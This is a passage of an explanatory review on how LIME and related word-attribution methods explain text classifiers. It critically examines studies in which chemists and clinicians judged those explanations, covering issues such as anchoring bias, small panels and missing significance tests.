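# Measuring agreement between LIME-style explanations of text classifiers and expert judgement

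## How LIME explains a text classifier

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of several labels, usually with a probability for each. Hospitals use them to sort clinical notes, and law firms use them to sort documents. Most accurate classifiers are too complicated for anyone to tell by inspection why a text got its label. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain individual predictions after the model has been trained. These post-hoc local explanations usually take the form of feature attributions, which give each word a score meant to measure how much it moved the prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the most popular of these methods, and researchers often test it by having a chemist, lawyer or doctor look at the words it picks out.

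Puerto, Kellett and colleagues (2022) give a typical example from chemistry in *Assessing the trade-off between prediction accuracy and interpretability for topic modeling*. They sorted abstracts about energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants, into four topics: characterization, modeling, processing and synthesis. One test abstract reports a theoretical study of how a compound breaks down in the gas phase. The team's software kept only its nouns and verbs, which left 37 words, 31 of them distinct. A classifier correctly labeled the abstract "modeling", with a probability of 0.42. LIME gave its highest score, 0.03, to the word "bond", followed by "ring_opene", a two-word phrase that the software had joined and trimmed, and then "reaction".

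An outsider would find this explanation hard to interpret. "Bond" and "reaction" could appear in almost any chemistry abstract, and the same text contains "theory" and "computation", which look like better evidence of modeling. A chemist can judge, so Puerto and colleagues gave the highlighted words to one of the experts who had labeled the abstracts, to find out which classifier's decisions matched the way a chemist would sort the documents. This expert saw the explanation before giving a verdict. Other researchers first have experts mark a rationale, the words they think justify the label, and then measure its overlap with the words that score highly.

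Human judgement can also expose a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is irrelevant to the task as an expert understands it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the held-out posts, but for one post LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A layperson can see that "Host" is irrelevant to religion, but it may take a specialist to spot an equivalent shortcut in chemistry or medicine.

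An expert's approval of an explanation is most directly evidence of its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to make its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other, so it matters what LIME's scores measure.

### The algorithm

LIME submits texts to the classifier and reads the probabilities it returns, so it needs no access to the classifier's internal workings. It explains one label at a time.

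1. LIME lists the distinct words of the text. Call their number d. A word that occurs ten times counts once.
2. It makes altered copies of the text. For each copy it draws a number s between 1 and d, every value being equally likely, picks s of the distinct words at random, and removes every occurrence of them.
3. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of the label.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
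5. It fits a linear model to the results by weighted regression. The inputs are d ones and zeros that mark which words are present, and the target is the recorded probability.
6. It reports the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative. In one illustration from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it.

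By default, the LIME package makes 5,000 altered copies of a text and reports ten words, according to its documentation. The 31 distinct words in the chemistry abstract have about two billion possible subsets. LIME tests only a tiny sample of these, so two runs on the same text can give somewhat different scores. For classifiers that take account of word order, the package has an option to treat each occurrence of a word separately.

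Ribeiro and colleagues state the procedure as an optimization problem. Let f be the classifier's probability for the label, x the original text, z an altered copy, and z′ the list of ones and zeros that describes the copy. The explanation is the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The first term is the weighted squared error between the predictions of g and f. The second penalizes complexity, and for text it is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Minimizing their sum exactly is intractable, so the original algorithm first picks K words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits the weights by least squares. The current package instead defaults to ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly, and if the user wants more than six words, it keeps those with the largest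 weights.

The weights π come from an exponential kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance, for text the cosine distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that for text this formula depends only on t = s/d, the fraction of distinct words that LIME has removed:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

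The width ν is 0.25 by default. (The package lists it as 25 because the code multiplies distances by 100.) A copy missing half its words then gets a weight of 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. Since s is uniform, the average copy is missing about half of the distinct words, so the "local" in LIME's name includes texts that are missing many of their words.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a classifier gives the three-word text "simulated bond cleavage" a probability of 0.85 for the label "modeling" and gives the altered copies the invented probabilities below.

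| Words left | Share of copies | Weight of each copy | Probability of "modeling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulated, bond | 1/9 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| simulated, cleavage | 1/9 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| bond, cleavage | 1/9 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| simulated | 1/9 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| bond | 1/9 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| cleavage | 1/9 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| none | 1/3 | 0.0003 | 0.25 |

Weighted least squares on these numbers, leaving out the small ridge penalty, gives "simulated" a weight of 0.52, "bond" 0.14 and "cleavage" 0.04, with an intercept of 0.13. The empty text makes up a third of the copies but has almost no influence on the fit. For the full text, the linear model predicts 0.13 + 0.52 + 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.83, close to the classifier's output of 0.85. It is less accurate for "simulated" alone, predicting 0.65 when the classifier's output is 0.60, because the classifier in this example is not quite linear. The package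 returns a measure of fit (R²) with each explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### What the scores amount to

For a few simple kinds of classifier, Mardaoui and Garreau worked out mathematically what LIME's weights converge to. When the number of copies is large and the kernel is very wide, so that all copies count about equally, the weight of word j in a long text is approximately

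3 × (average output over copies that keep word j) − 3 × (the same average, taken over all words in turn)

A word thus gets a high weight if the classifier's output is higher on average for copies that keep that word than for copies that keep a typical word. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if "food" is present and 0 if it is absent. Its average output is 1 for copies that keep "food". For copies that keep some other given word, the average is about 2/3, because copies that keep any given word tend to have few deletions. The weight of "food" is therefore 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 and every other word's weight is 0, which is correct.

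The result that bears most on real classifiers concerns linear models on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) represents a document by one number per dictionary word, which is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau use, a word that occurs m times in the document, and that appears in N_j of the N documents in the collection, gets the value m × v, where

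v = log((N + 1) / (N_j + 1)) + 1

In a collection of 999 documents, v is 1 for a word that appears in all of them and about 5.6 for a word that appears in nine. The last step is to divide each document's values by a common factor so that their squares sum to one.

A linear model multiplies each TF-IDF value by a coefficient and adds up the products. For such a model, LIME's weight for a word is approximately

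1.36 × (the model's coefficient for the word) × (the word's TF-IDF value in the text)

A word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 gets a weight of about 1.36 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.82. The 1.36 comes from the common factor, which shrinks when LIME deletes words, raising the TF-IDF values of the surviving words. The average rise is 22% for a word known to have survived, and 15% if a second given word has survived too. The derivation combines these as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36. Since this constant is the same for every word, LIME ranks words by the coefficient times the TF-IDF value, which is exactly what each word contributes to a linear model's output.

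LIME also gives sensible explanations of decision trees that test for the presence of words. If the output depends on several words all being present, LIME gives those words large weights and the others weights close to zero. LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each, apart from sampling noise, so in principle one can understand the explanation of a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) through the explanations of its individual trees.

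Experiments on simple models agree with the theory. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) measured how well explanations recovered the most important words in logistic classifiers of restaurant and film reviews, where the true contribution of each word is known. LIME did better than Anchors, a method that returns a short list of words sufficient for the prediction. With a classifier that used only "good" (coefficient +5) and "love" (−1), LIME gave weight to only those two words, while Anchors returned only "good". Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier trained logistic models and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one text. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average.

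This supports using LIME to interpret simple models that work directly on words, but the theory has large gaps for the different kinds of classifiers that people most want explained.

The formula for linear models assumes a very wide kernel, and the default is not very wide. In Mardaoui and Garreau's simulations, the formula still closely matched LIME's default output, but in one review the weight of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. Their guarantee that the weights settle as the number of copies grows is also weak in practice. The number of copies the theorem requires grows with the ninth power of d and with e^(10/ν²). At the default width the second factor alone is about 10^69, while LIME uses 5,000 copies. The requirement is surely far higher than necessary, since repeated runs on texts of about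 30 distinct words landed near the predicted values, but that evidence is experimental. The analysis also leaves out the step in which LIME selects a few words to report.

The bigger gap is in the type of model. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) extended the theory to a small neural network with attention, the mechanism modern language models use to combine information from different words. They found that a word's LIME weight is approximately proportional to the difference between its contribution to the output and that of a placeholder in the same position. The choice of placeholder therefore affects the weights, and a word that contributes about as much as the placeholder will get a weight near zero.

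But their network has only one layer and lacks the additional non-linear steps of a real language model. The proof requires every word in the text to be different, although the formula held up in experiments on texts with repeated words. The proof also treats words as the model's basic units, whereas many models split words into fragments. It assumes that LIME replaces deleted words with a placeholder, but the package removes them by default. So no formula connects LIME's weights to the parameters of a classifier built on a full-sized language model, and evidence that the weights are faithful has to come from experiments.

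### SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion

Studies of expert agreement often set LIME beside three other attribution methods.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores each word by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This value is the change in the classifier's output when the word is added to those already present, averaged over all possible orders of adding the words. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the output for the full text and the expected output when no words are known.

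*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that requires access to the inside of a neural network. It moves in small steps from a neutral baseline (for text, typically a vector of zeros) to the actual input, adding up the gradient, which is the sensitivity of the output to each input number. The score of input i is (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F/∂x_i dα, where F is the network's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline and α is the position along the straight line between them. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline.

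Occlusion removes or masks one word at a time and records how far the output drops. Sarpong and Commey (2026) group it with LIME in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* because both methods' scores depend on the choice of altered inputs.

On the three-word text, occlusion gives "simulated" 0.55, "bond" 0.15 and "cleavage" 0.05. SHAP, with the empty text as its baseline, gives 0.47, 0.12 and 0.02, which before rounding add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.85 and 0.25. LIME's weights were 0.52, 0.14 and 0.04. All three methods rank the words in the same order and differ only in the sizes of the values. However, this example is nearly linear, and the methods can disagree much more on longer texts and with more complicated classifiers.

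SHAP and LIME are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and changes the kernel. The new kernel gives infinite weight to the full text and to the empty text, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly on both. LIME's kernel does not force this match, so its linear model predicted 0.83 for the full text when the classifier's output was 0.85. Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that match the output exactly, give nothing to absent features, and never fall when a feature's contribution rises. They regard LIME's settings as heuristic for that reason.

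Shapley values still depend on a choice about what it means for a word to be absent, so SHAP is not the correct answer that LIME approximates. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. Their example is a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients splits the credit equally if the baseline is (0, 0) and gives it all to the second input if the baseline is (1, 0), and each result is correct for its baseline.

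### How a document becomes numbers

The theory for linear models and trees assumes that the classifier works on words, or on TF-IDF values that correspond to words one for one. Many classifiers instead work on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or document but in which no single number stands for a particular word. Puerto and colleagues compared three ways of making embeddings, passing the result to a random forest each time.

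Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a statistical model of a collection of documents. It assumes that each document is a mixture of topics and that each topic is a set of word probabilities, so one topic might give high probability to "crystal" and "density" and another to "simulation" and "energy". LDA infers the topics from the texts without using the labels, and it ignores word order. The embedding of a document is the list of its topic proportions. Puerto and colleagues used 100 topics, so each embedding has 100 numbers.

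Word2vec is a small neural network that learns to predict a word from its neighbors, or the neighbors from the word. Training gives each word a vector (a list of numbers), which is useful because words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. A word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so "bond" has the same vector in chemistry and in finance. Puerto and colleagues represented each document by averaging the 200-number vectors of its words.

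BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a much deeper network trained beforehand on a large body of general text. It uses attention to compute each word's vector from the word itself and the words on both sides of it, so the vector for "bond" changes with the sentence. Puerto and colleagues summed each word's vectors from the last 12 layers, then averaged the sums across words to get 768 numbers per document.

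LIME deletes words before the text is embedded, so its scores describe the embedding and the forest together. The effect of a deletion depends on the embedding. With averaged word2vec vectors, removing one occurrence of a word from a 37-word text moves the average by only 1/36 of the gap between that word's vector and the average, and leaves the other words' vectors unchanged. With BERT, the vectors of the remaining words also change, since each depends on its context. With LDA, the model re-estimates the topic proportions from the remaining words. The closed-form result for decision trees does not apply to any of the three, because the trees in these forests split on numbers in the embedding, not directly on the presence of a word.

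The three classifiers each gave the abstract about the decomposing compound a different label. The BERT-based classifier labeled it "modeling" because of the word "bond". The LDA-based classifier gave "modeling" a probability of 0.31 and "characterization" 0.34, of which the word "decomposition" contributed 0.16. The word2vec-based classifier labeled it "processing", with a probability of 0.44, of which "process" contributed 0.05. In this dataset "processing" means the modification of energetic chemicals, but in the abstract "process" comes straight after "reaction" and seems to refer to the way the molecule falls apart. A lay reader may still find the word2vec explanation the most sensible of the three.

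## Studies in which an expert judges the explanation after seeing it

The most direct way to test an explanation is to ask an expert whether it makes sense. Puerto and colleagues showed a chemist explanations from each of their three classifiers, and the chemist accepted more of them when the classifier used BERT than when it used LDA or word2vec. How informative this result is depends on which abstracts the team used and what the chemist had to decide.

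### The energetic-materials study

The team started from 700 abstracts, which the chemist Ruth Doherty had sorted into nine topics. To avoid very unequal classes, they kept only four topics, covering 474 abstracts. These were "characterization" (the physical properties of energetic materials), "modeling" (methods for simulating how molecules behave), "synthesis" (producing energetic compounds) and "processing" (modifying them). A second chemist, Rodanthi Nikopoulou, then labeled the 474 abstracts independently, and the team kept the 258 on which the two chemists agreed.

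The study dropped 46% of the abstracts because two specialists disagreed about the topic. Such disagreement is unsurprising, since a paper on energetic materials often has more than one relevant topic. Removing the disputed abstracts gave cleaner labels but left the classifiers and the judge with only fairly clear cases. Agreement would probably be lower on an unfiltered collection.

Both chemists used the same four rules to assign topics. A topic applied if the title contained its name or a word derived from it, if the title contained a direct synonym, if the introduction or conclusion contained a word from the topic's keyword list, or if most of the key words in the abstract related to the topic.

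The team trained on two thirds of the abstracts and held out 86 for testing. They tried several kinds of classifier, settled on a random forest because it predicted best, and tuned it separately for each embedding. The three resulting classifiers were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points. They differed more in precision and recall. BERT had the highest precision (the share of abstracts given a label that belong to it), and LDA had the highest recall (the share of abstracts belonging to a label that the classifier finds).

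Each of the 86 test abstracts accounts for 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, so three accuracies measured on them could not be that close without being identical. The figures presumably come from the team's three-fold cross-validation. The classifiers may have differed by more on the 86 abstracts that the chemist judged.

One of the two chemists then inspected LIME's output for the 86 test abstracts under each classifier, using this procedure:

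1. Collect the words to which LIME gives the most weight for the predicted label.
2. Check whether any of them is too vague. A vague word is acceptable if it helps to tell a story together with the words around it. Otherwise the explanation is illogical.
3. Check whether the words fit a different label better. If they do, the explanation is illogical.
4. If no word is too vague and the story fits the predicted topic, the explanation is logical.

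The agreement score is c/N, where N is the number of test abstracts and c is the number of explanations that the chemist found logical. It was about 78% for BERT, 65% for LDA and 59% for word2vec.

### How certain the ranking is

Puerto and colleagues write that BERT "significantly outperformed" the other embeddings on this score, but they report no significance test or confidence intervals. The following calculations are mine. The percentages imply about 67, 56 and 51 logical explanations out of 86, and the last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion.

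| Embedding | Logical explanations (of 86) | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67 | 78% | 68–85% |
| LDA | 56 | 65% | 55–74% |
| word2vec | 51 | 59% | 49–69% |

The intervals overlap a good deal. A simple comparison of two proportions gives a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference) of about 0.06 for BERT against LDA, about 0.01 for BERT against word2vec, and 0.43 for LDA against word2vec.

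That comparison treats the verdicts on each classifier as a separate sample, which is wrong here because the chemist judged the same 86 abstracts three times. The right test is a paired one, such as McNemar's, which uses only the abstracts on which two classifiers got different verdicts. The paper does not report those counts, but its totals limit the possibilities. BERT had 11 more logical explanations than LDA. At one extreme, the chemist would have accepted only BERT's explanation for 11 abstracts and only LDA's for none, which gives an exact p-value of 0.001. At the other, the split would be 30 to 19 in BERT's favor, which gives 0.15. For BERT against word2vec, the possible p-values range from 0.00003 to 0.04.

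BERT's lead over word2vec is therefore significant at the 5% level whatever the missing counts are, although a p-value of 0.04 would be weak evidence with three pairs to compare. BERT's lead over LDA could be due to chance. These p-values account only for the random choice of test abstracts. A different chemist might have reached different verdicts, and that uncertainty could easily be larger.

### What the chemist was agreeing with

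The chemist who judged the explanations was one of the two who had labeled the data, and both are among the paper's authors. They labeled the abstracts separately, but the paper does not mention any blinding when the explanations were judged. LIME's display shows the predicted label and the probabilities beside the highlighted text, so the chemist could see the classifier's prediction and may also have known which embedding it used. A judge who expected BERT to do best could have unknowingly judged its explanations more generously. The paper also does not state the order in which the chemist saw the three explanations of an abstract, and the judgement of the first could have influenced the others.

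A different problem is that all four labeling rules look for particular words, and LIME's output is a list of words. A chemist who has labeled abstracts as "modeling" because they contain "simulation" will naturally accept "simulation" as a reason for the label. The score therefore partly measures whether the classifier has relearned the keyword lists. That is a sensible goal for this classifier, since the keywords largely define the right answer, but it makes the score a poor guide to tasks in which experts decide by reading whole sentences, such as judging from a clinical note whether a patient is getting worse.

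The procedure also confuses whether the prediction is right with whether the words make sense. Under step 3, an explanation fails if its words fit another label better, which will often happen simply because the classifier chose the wrong label. The two questions can have different answers, as in the abstract about the decomposing compound. The BERT-based classifier labeled it correctly, but a strict judge might reject "bond" and "reaction" as too vague. A judge who looked only at the words might accept "process" as a reason for "processing", the wrong label chosen by the word2vec-based classifier. The paper does not report the chemist's verdict on either explanation.

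Steps 2 and 4 are also hard to reconcile, because step 2 allows a vague word if it helps tell a story, while step 4 requires no word to be too vague. Two chemists could both follow the procedure carefully and get different totals.

The gap between 78% and 59% may still be real. The classifiers were about equally accurate in cross-validation, so wrong predictions probably do not account for all of it, and BERT's sensitivity to context is one of several possible causes. But the mixture affects the level of all three scores, so an agreement of 78% does not mean that the classifier used sensible words 78% of the time. To separate the two questions, one would need to know how many of the accepted explanations belonged to correct predictions.

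### Right labels with irrelevant words

Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, do give that breakdown. They trained classifiers to assign patient safety reports, which hospital staff write when something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, to one of seven types of event, such as "medication related" or "equipment or devices". The reports came from the maternity units of one hospital in the southeastern United States. The best classifier using embeddings from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, was right on 95 of the 126 test reports (75%), and the best using TF-IDF values was right on 84 (67%).

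The RoBERTa-based classifier correctly labeled one report "medication related", and LIME highlighted "ketorolac", "ibuprofen" and "doses", which fit the label. It also correctly labeled another report "equipment or devices", but there LIME highlighted "our", "handle" and "or". Chen and colleagues conclude that the classifier reached the right label for the second report by relying on irrelevant words. The prediction would count as correct when measuring accuracy, so only someone who looked at the explanation would have a reason to doubt it.

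In this study, two graduate students in human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment and systems, graded the explanations. They may have judged one or two of these words too harshly. In hospital notes "OR" is short for operating room, and a handle can be part of an instrument. An experienced nurse reading the report could tell whether the words had those meanings.

The students decided independently, for each of the 126 reports, whether any highlighted word was relevant to the predicted type of event, and settled their differences by discussion. Their initial verdicts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published figures give this breakdown:

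| | At least one relevant word | No relevant word |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 78 | 17 |
| Prediction wrong | 15 | 16 |

The classifier was right on 84% of the reports with a relevant word and on 52% of the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that staff should look more carefully at reports where LIME highlights nothing relevant. This seems like good advice, because those reports make up about a quarter of the total but contain half of the errors. However, the students accepted the explanations for the other half of the errors. For example, one report about an equipment event was misclassified as "medication related". LIME highlighted "pitocin" and "pump", and the label looks reasonable because pitocin is a drug used to induce labor.

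Part of the gap between 84% and 52% comes from the question the students were asked, so the gap alone doesn't show that LIME reveals when the classifier is using good reasons. The students judged relevance to the *predicted* type. A report about a medication error contains many words to do with medication, so if the prediction is "medication related", even a random handful of words has a fair chance of including a relevant one. If the prediction is "supplies", the chance is lower. Random highlights would therefore also produce some gap, and without a random control there is no way to tell how much of the observed gap is due to LIME.

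### Clinicians' reactions to highlighted notes

To find out what clinicians think of such explanations, Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 people with clinical training, of whom 78% were nurses and 9% physicians. The classifier, built on a medical version of BERT, used the notes that staff write when a patient is admitted to intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in the hospital. Each participant saw one example of each of four kinds of explanation:

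- LIME highlights, in one color for death and another for survival, with darker shades for more important words
- highlights based on the network's attention weights
- the three most similar past patients with the predicted outcome
- reasons for and against the prediction, written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4

Fourteen participants said that the words LIME highlighted matched their own thinking. One approved of "intubated" and "unresponsive", and another was pleased to see a dark shade on the patient's age. A few objected that some of the words were unrelated to the outcome or came from parts of the note irrelevant to it. Participants liked the attention highlights much less. Twenty-one complained about their relevance, and several were bothered by highlights on words like "of" and "with".

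The figure of 14 out of 32 counts participants who made a certain kind of comment about a single example, so it is not an agreement rate in the sense used in the chemistry study. Participants who did not comment on the point may also have found the words sensible. Hou and Wang had also checked beforehand that none of the examples contained obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This is reasonable in a survey that compares formats, but it means the survey cannot show how often LIME's output on these notes would make sense to a nurse.

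GPT-4's written reasons were the most popular explanations, with 15 participants ranking them first, compared with 12 for LIME. Participants also found them the most reasonable of the four, with no negative ratings. But GPT-4 had no part in the prediction. It received the note and the predicted outcome and produced arguments that a clinician might give. Nothing in the procedure tied those arguments to what the classifier had used, so although they were plausible, there is no particular reason to think they were faithful.

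The classifier was not very good. Its accuracy (the same as micro-F1 for this kind of task) was 87.9%, but predicting survival for everyone would have been right 89.6% of the time, since 8,797 of the 9,822 patients in the test data survived. The classifier had learned something, because its macro-F1 score, which gives the two outcomes equal weight, was 66%, compared with 47% for always predicting survival. But "intubated" and "unresponsive" look like good reasons to expect a death even if the classifier weighs them badly.

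### The same scores in a different display

An expert's opinion of an explanation also depends on how the software presents it. The CHiRPE system uses transcripts of clinical interviews to identify young people at high risk of psychosis. It divides each interview into 15 symptom domains, such as suspiciousness. A language model summarizes each part, a BERT-based classifier labels the summaries, and SHAP scores the words. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants to rate seven ways of displaying the result, from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

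| Display | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Text with highlighted words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom domains | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
| Symptom chart with one written summary | 4.32 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |

The symptom chart averages the word scores within each symptom domain. It contains no new information about the classifier, but the averaging alone raised the rating by about one and a half points over the chart of words. Fong and colleagues argue that clinicians reason about symptoms and not about isolated words, which seems right. An expert may therefore reject a list of words because it is a poor format, even if the classifier used the text sensibly. LIME's usual output closely resembles the two displays that got the lowest ratings.

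The higher ratings do not show that the explanations became more faithful. A language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the summaries, and an automated check found that about 7% of their statements contradicted the source. The raters could not have noticed this from a sample display, and they were asked whether they could understand why the system had made its decision, not whether the explanation was faithful. Only five people rated how well the displays fit clinical reasoning. On a scale of 1 to 7, they gave the word chart 2.0 and the symptom chart with a summary 6.0.

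The questionnaire's introduction may also have raised the ratings. Before rating anything, participants read that the system identifies young people at high risk with an accuracy above 90%, which the introduction described as "very exciting". It did not mention that 84% of the transcripts came from people labeled high-risk, so a program that always answered "high-risk" would be right about 84% of the time. The introduction applied equally to all seven displays, so it cannot easily explain why their ratings differed.

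Small panels are normal in this field. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations from clinical software, and found that the studies typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in a diagnosis and their trust, which is beneficial only if the software is reliable. However, the explanations often did not fit the way clinicians reason.

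### How the explanation can sway the judge

Judging an explanation after seeing it is less work for the expert than marking up a text from scratch, and it lets the expert accept a good reason that he or she would not have thought of. An abstract may contain a dozen words that justify the label "modeling", and it would be unfair to fail LIME for picking different ones from the chemist. This method is also good for finding absurdities, such as the equipment report that the classifier apparently labeled correctly because of the word "our". Approval is harder to interpret than rejection, because people are good at making sense of whatever they are shown.

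Rahimi and Jain (2022) measured this tendency in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*. They showed 56 lay people ten product and restaurant reviews, each with a classifier's verdict (positive or negative) and some highlighted words. In five reviews, the highlighted words were the five most important according to a gradient-based method, and in the other five they were random words from outside the top five. Participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly supported the classification. On average, they accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations (80%) and 2.59 of the five random ones (52%).

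If the chemist had been that generous, word2vec's 59% would be barely better than random. A specialist following a written procedure is presumably stricter than a lay reader of restaurant reviews, and a random word in a short review may well express some sentiment. But mixing random highlights in with the real ones is the only way to know how strict a judge is, and neither Puerto and colleagues nor the three teams that worked with medical texts did this.

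Judges are also prone to what psychologists call belief bias, which means evaluating an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) tested how this bias affects evaluations of explanations. Participants had to predict which answer a model would pick out of a passage of text, whether or not it was the correct one. One model answered questions well. The researchers had trained the other to find the last word of the question and answer with that word's first occurrence in the passage.

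Without explanations, participants predicted the silly model's answer only 16% of the time, and in 48% of cases they gave the correct answer instead, even though they saw the model's actual answer after every question. Highlighting words helped a lot, but the better method depended on the model. Participants predicted the good model's answer 84% of the time with integrated gradients and 79% with plain gradients. For the silly model, the figures were 58% with integrated gradients and 69% with plain gradients. Testing only the good model would have led to choosing the wrong method for cases where a model behaves unexpectedly, which is when people most need an explanation.

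Experts usually know the right label, and this can affect their verdicts on an explanation. When a classifier is right, a chemist can supply the reasons from their own knowledge and only needs to find a few of them among the highlighted words to approve the explanation. Researchers would learn more by including some classifiers they had deliberately trained on a shortcut and checking whether the experts' approval fell.

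*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports user studies in which people saw a sentence with its word scores and rated how important each word had been to the model. People gave lower ratings to short words, even though the display explicitly showed each word's importance. If chemists do the same, they will rate "decomposition" as more important than "bond" when the two words have equal scores.

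Seeing a suggestion can also change people's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers label quotations from community conversations about health and vaccines, with five workers per quotation. Without help, the majority labels matched GPT-4's labels 40% of the time. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were presented. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

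The workers also agreed with each other more when the suggestions were already highlighted, with full consensus among the five rising from 8% to 38%. High agreement between judges is much weaker evidence that their verdicts are reliable when they have all seen the same suggestion. This applies to some extent to the kappa of 0.83 in the patient-safety study, where both students saw the predicted label and the same highlighted words.

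The judgement also depends on who the judge is and how much work it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that software had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Those who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. A study with only one judge could therefore get a different score with a different judge.

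Most of these experiments used lay people, and one might hope that experts are harder to influence. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. They first did this alone, and then again after a break of two weeks with an AI system's estimate on the screen. A common measure of influence in such experiments is the weight of advice:

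(F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and then settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's initial estimate did. In about 7% of cases, an expert abandoned a correct estimate in favour of a wrong one from the AI. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

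The AI made the experts more accurate overall, so it was often reasonable for them to move towards its estimate. The task also involved images and percentages, so we cannot infer from it how strongly a chemist's view of an abstract would shift after seeing LIME's highlights. Researchers could measure that shift with a similar design, in which an expert marks the words that justify a label, looks at LIME's output some weeks later, and marks the text again. The chemist and the clinicians in the studies above saw the highlighted words first, so there is no record of which words they would have chosen on their own.

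## Studies that compare explanations with words experts marked beforehand

Experts in these studies mark the words that justify a label before they see any explanation, so the explanation cannot influence their choices. Researchers can then use a formula to score any number of classifiers and explanation methods against the same marks, without consulting the experts again.

In these studies, an explanation loses points for picking good reasons that the expert did not mark. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, therefore distinguishes sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence to support the label, from comprehensive ones, which contain all of it. Asking for comprehensive marks does not fully solve the problem. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021),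 a lawyer marked every relevant paragraph in 50 human-rights cases and noted that part of a rationale could be enough to justify the label. An explanation that picks only that part can be convincing and still score well below 100%.

### The scores on a ten-word text

Suppose a text has ten different words and an expert marks words 2, 3, 7 and 8. LIME ranks word 3 first, followed by 7, 1, 9 and 2, and ranks word 8 eighth. Several scores require each word to be either selected or not, so we select LIME's top four words to match the number the expert marked. Two of them, 3 and 7, are also in the expert's rationale.

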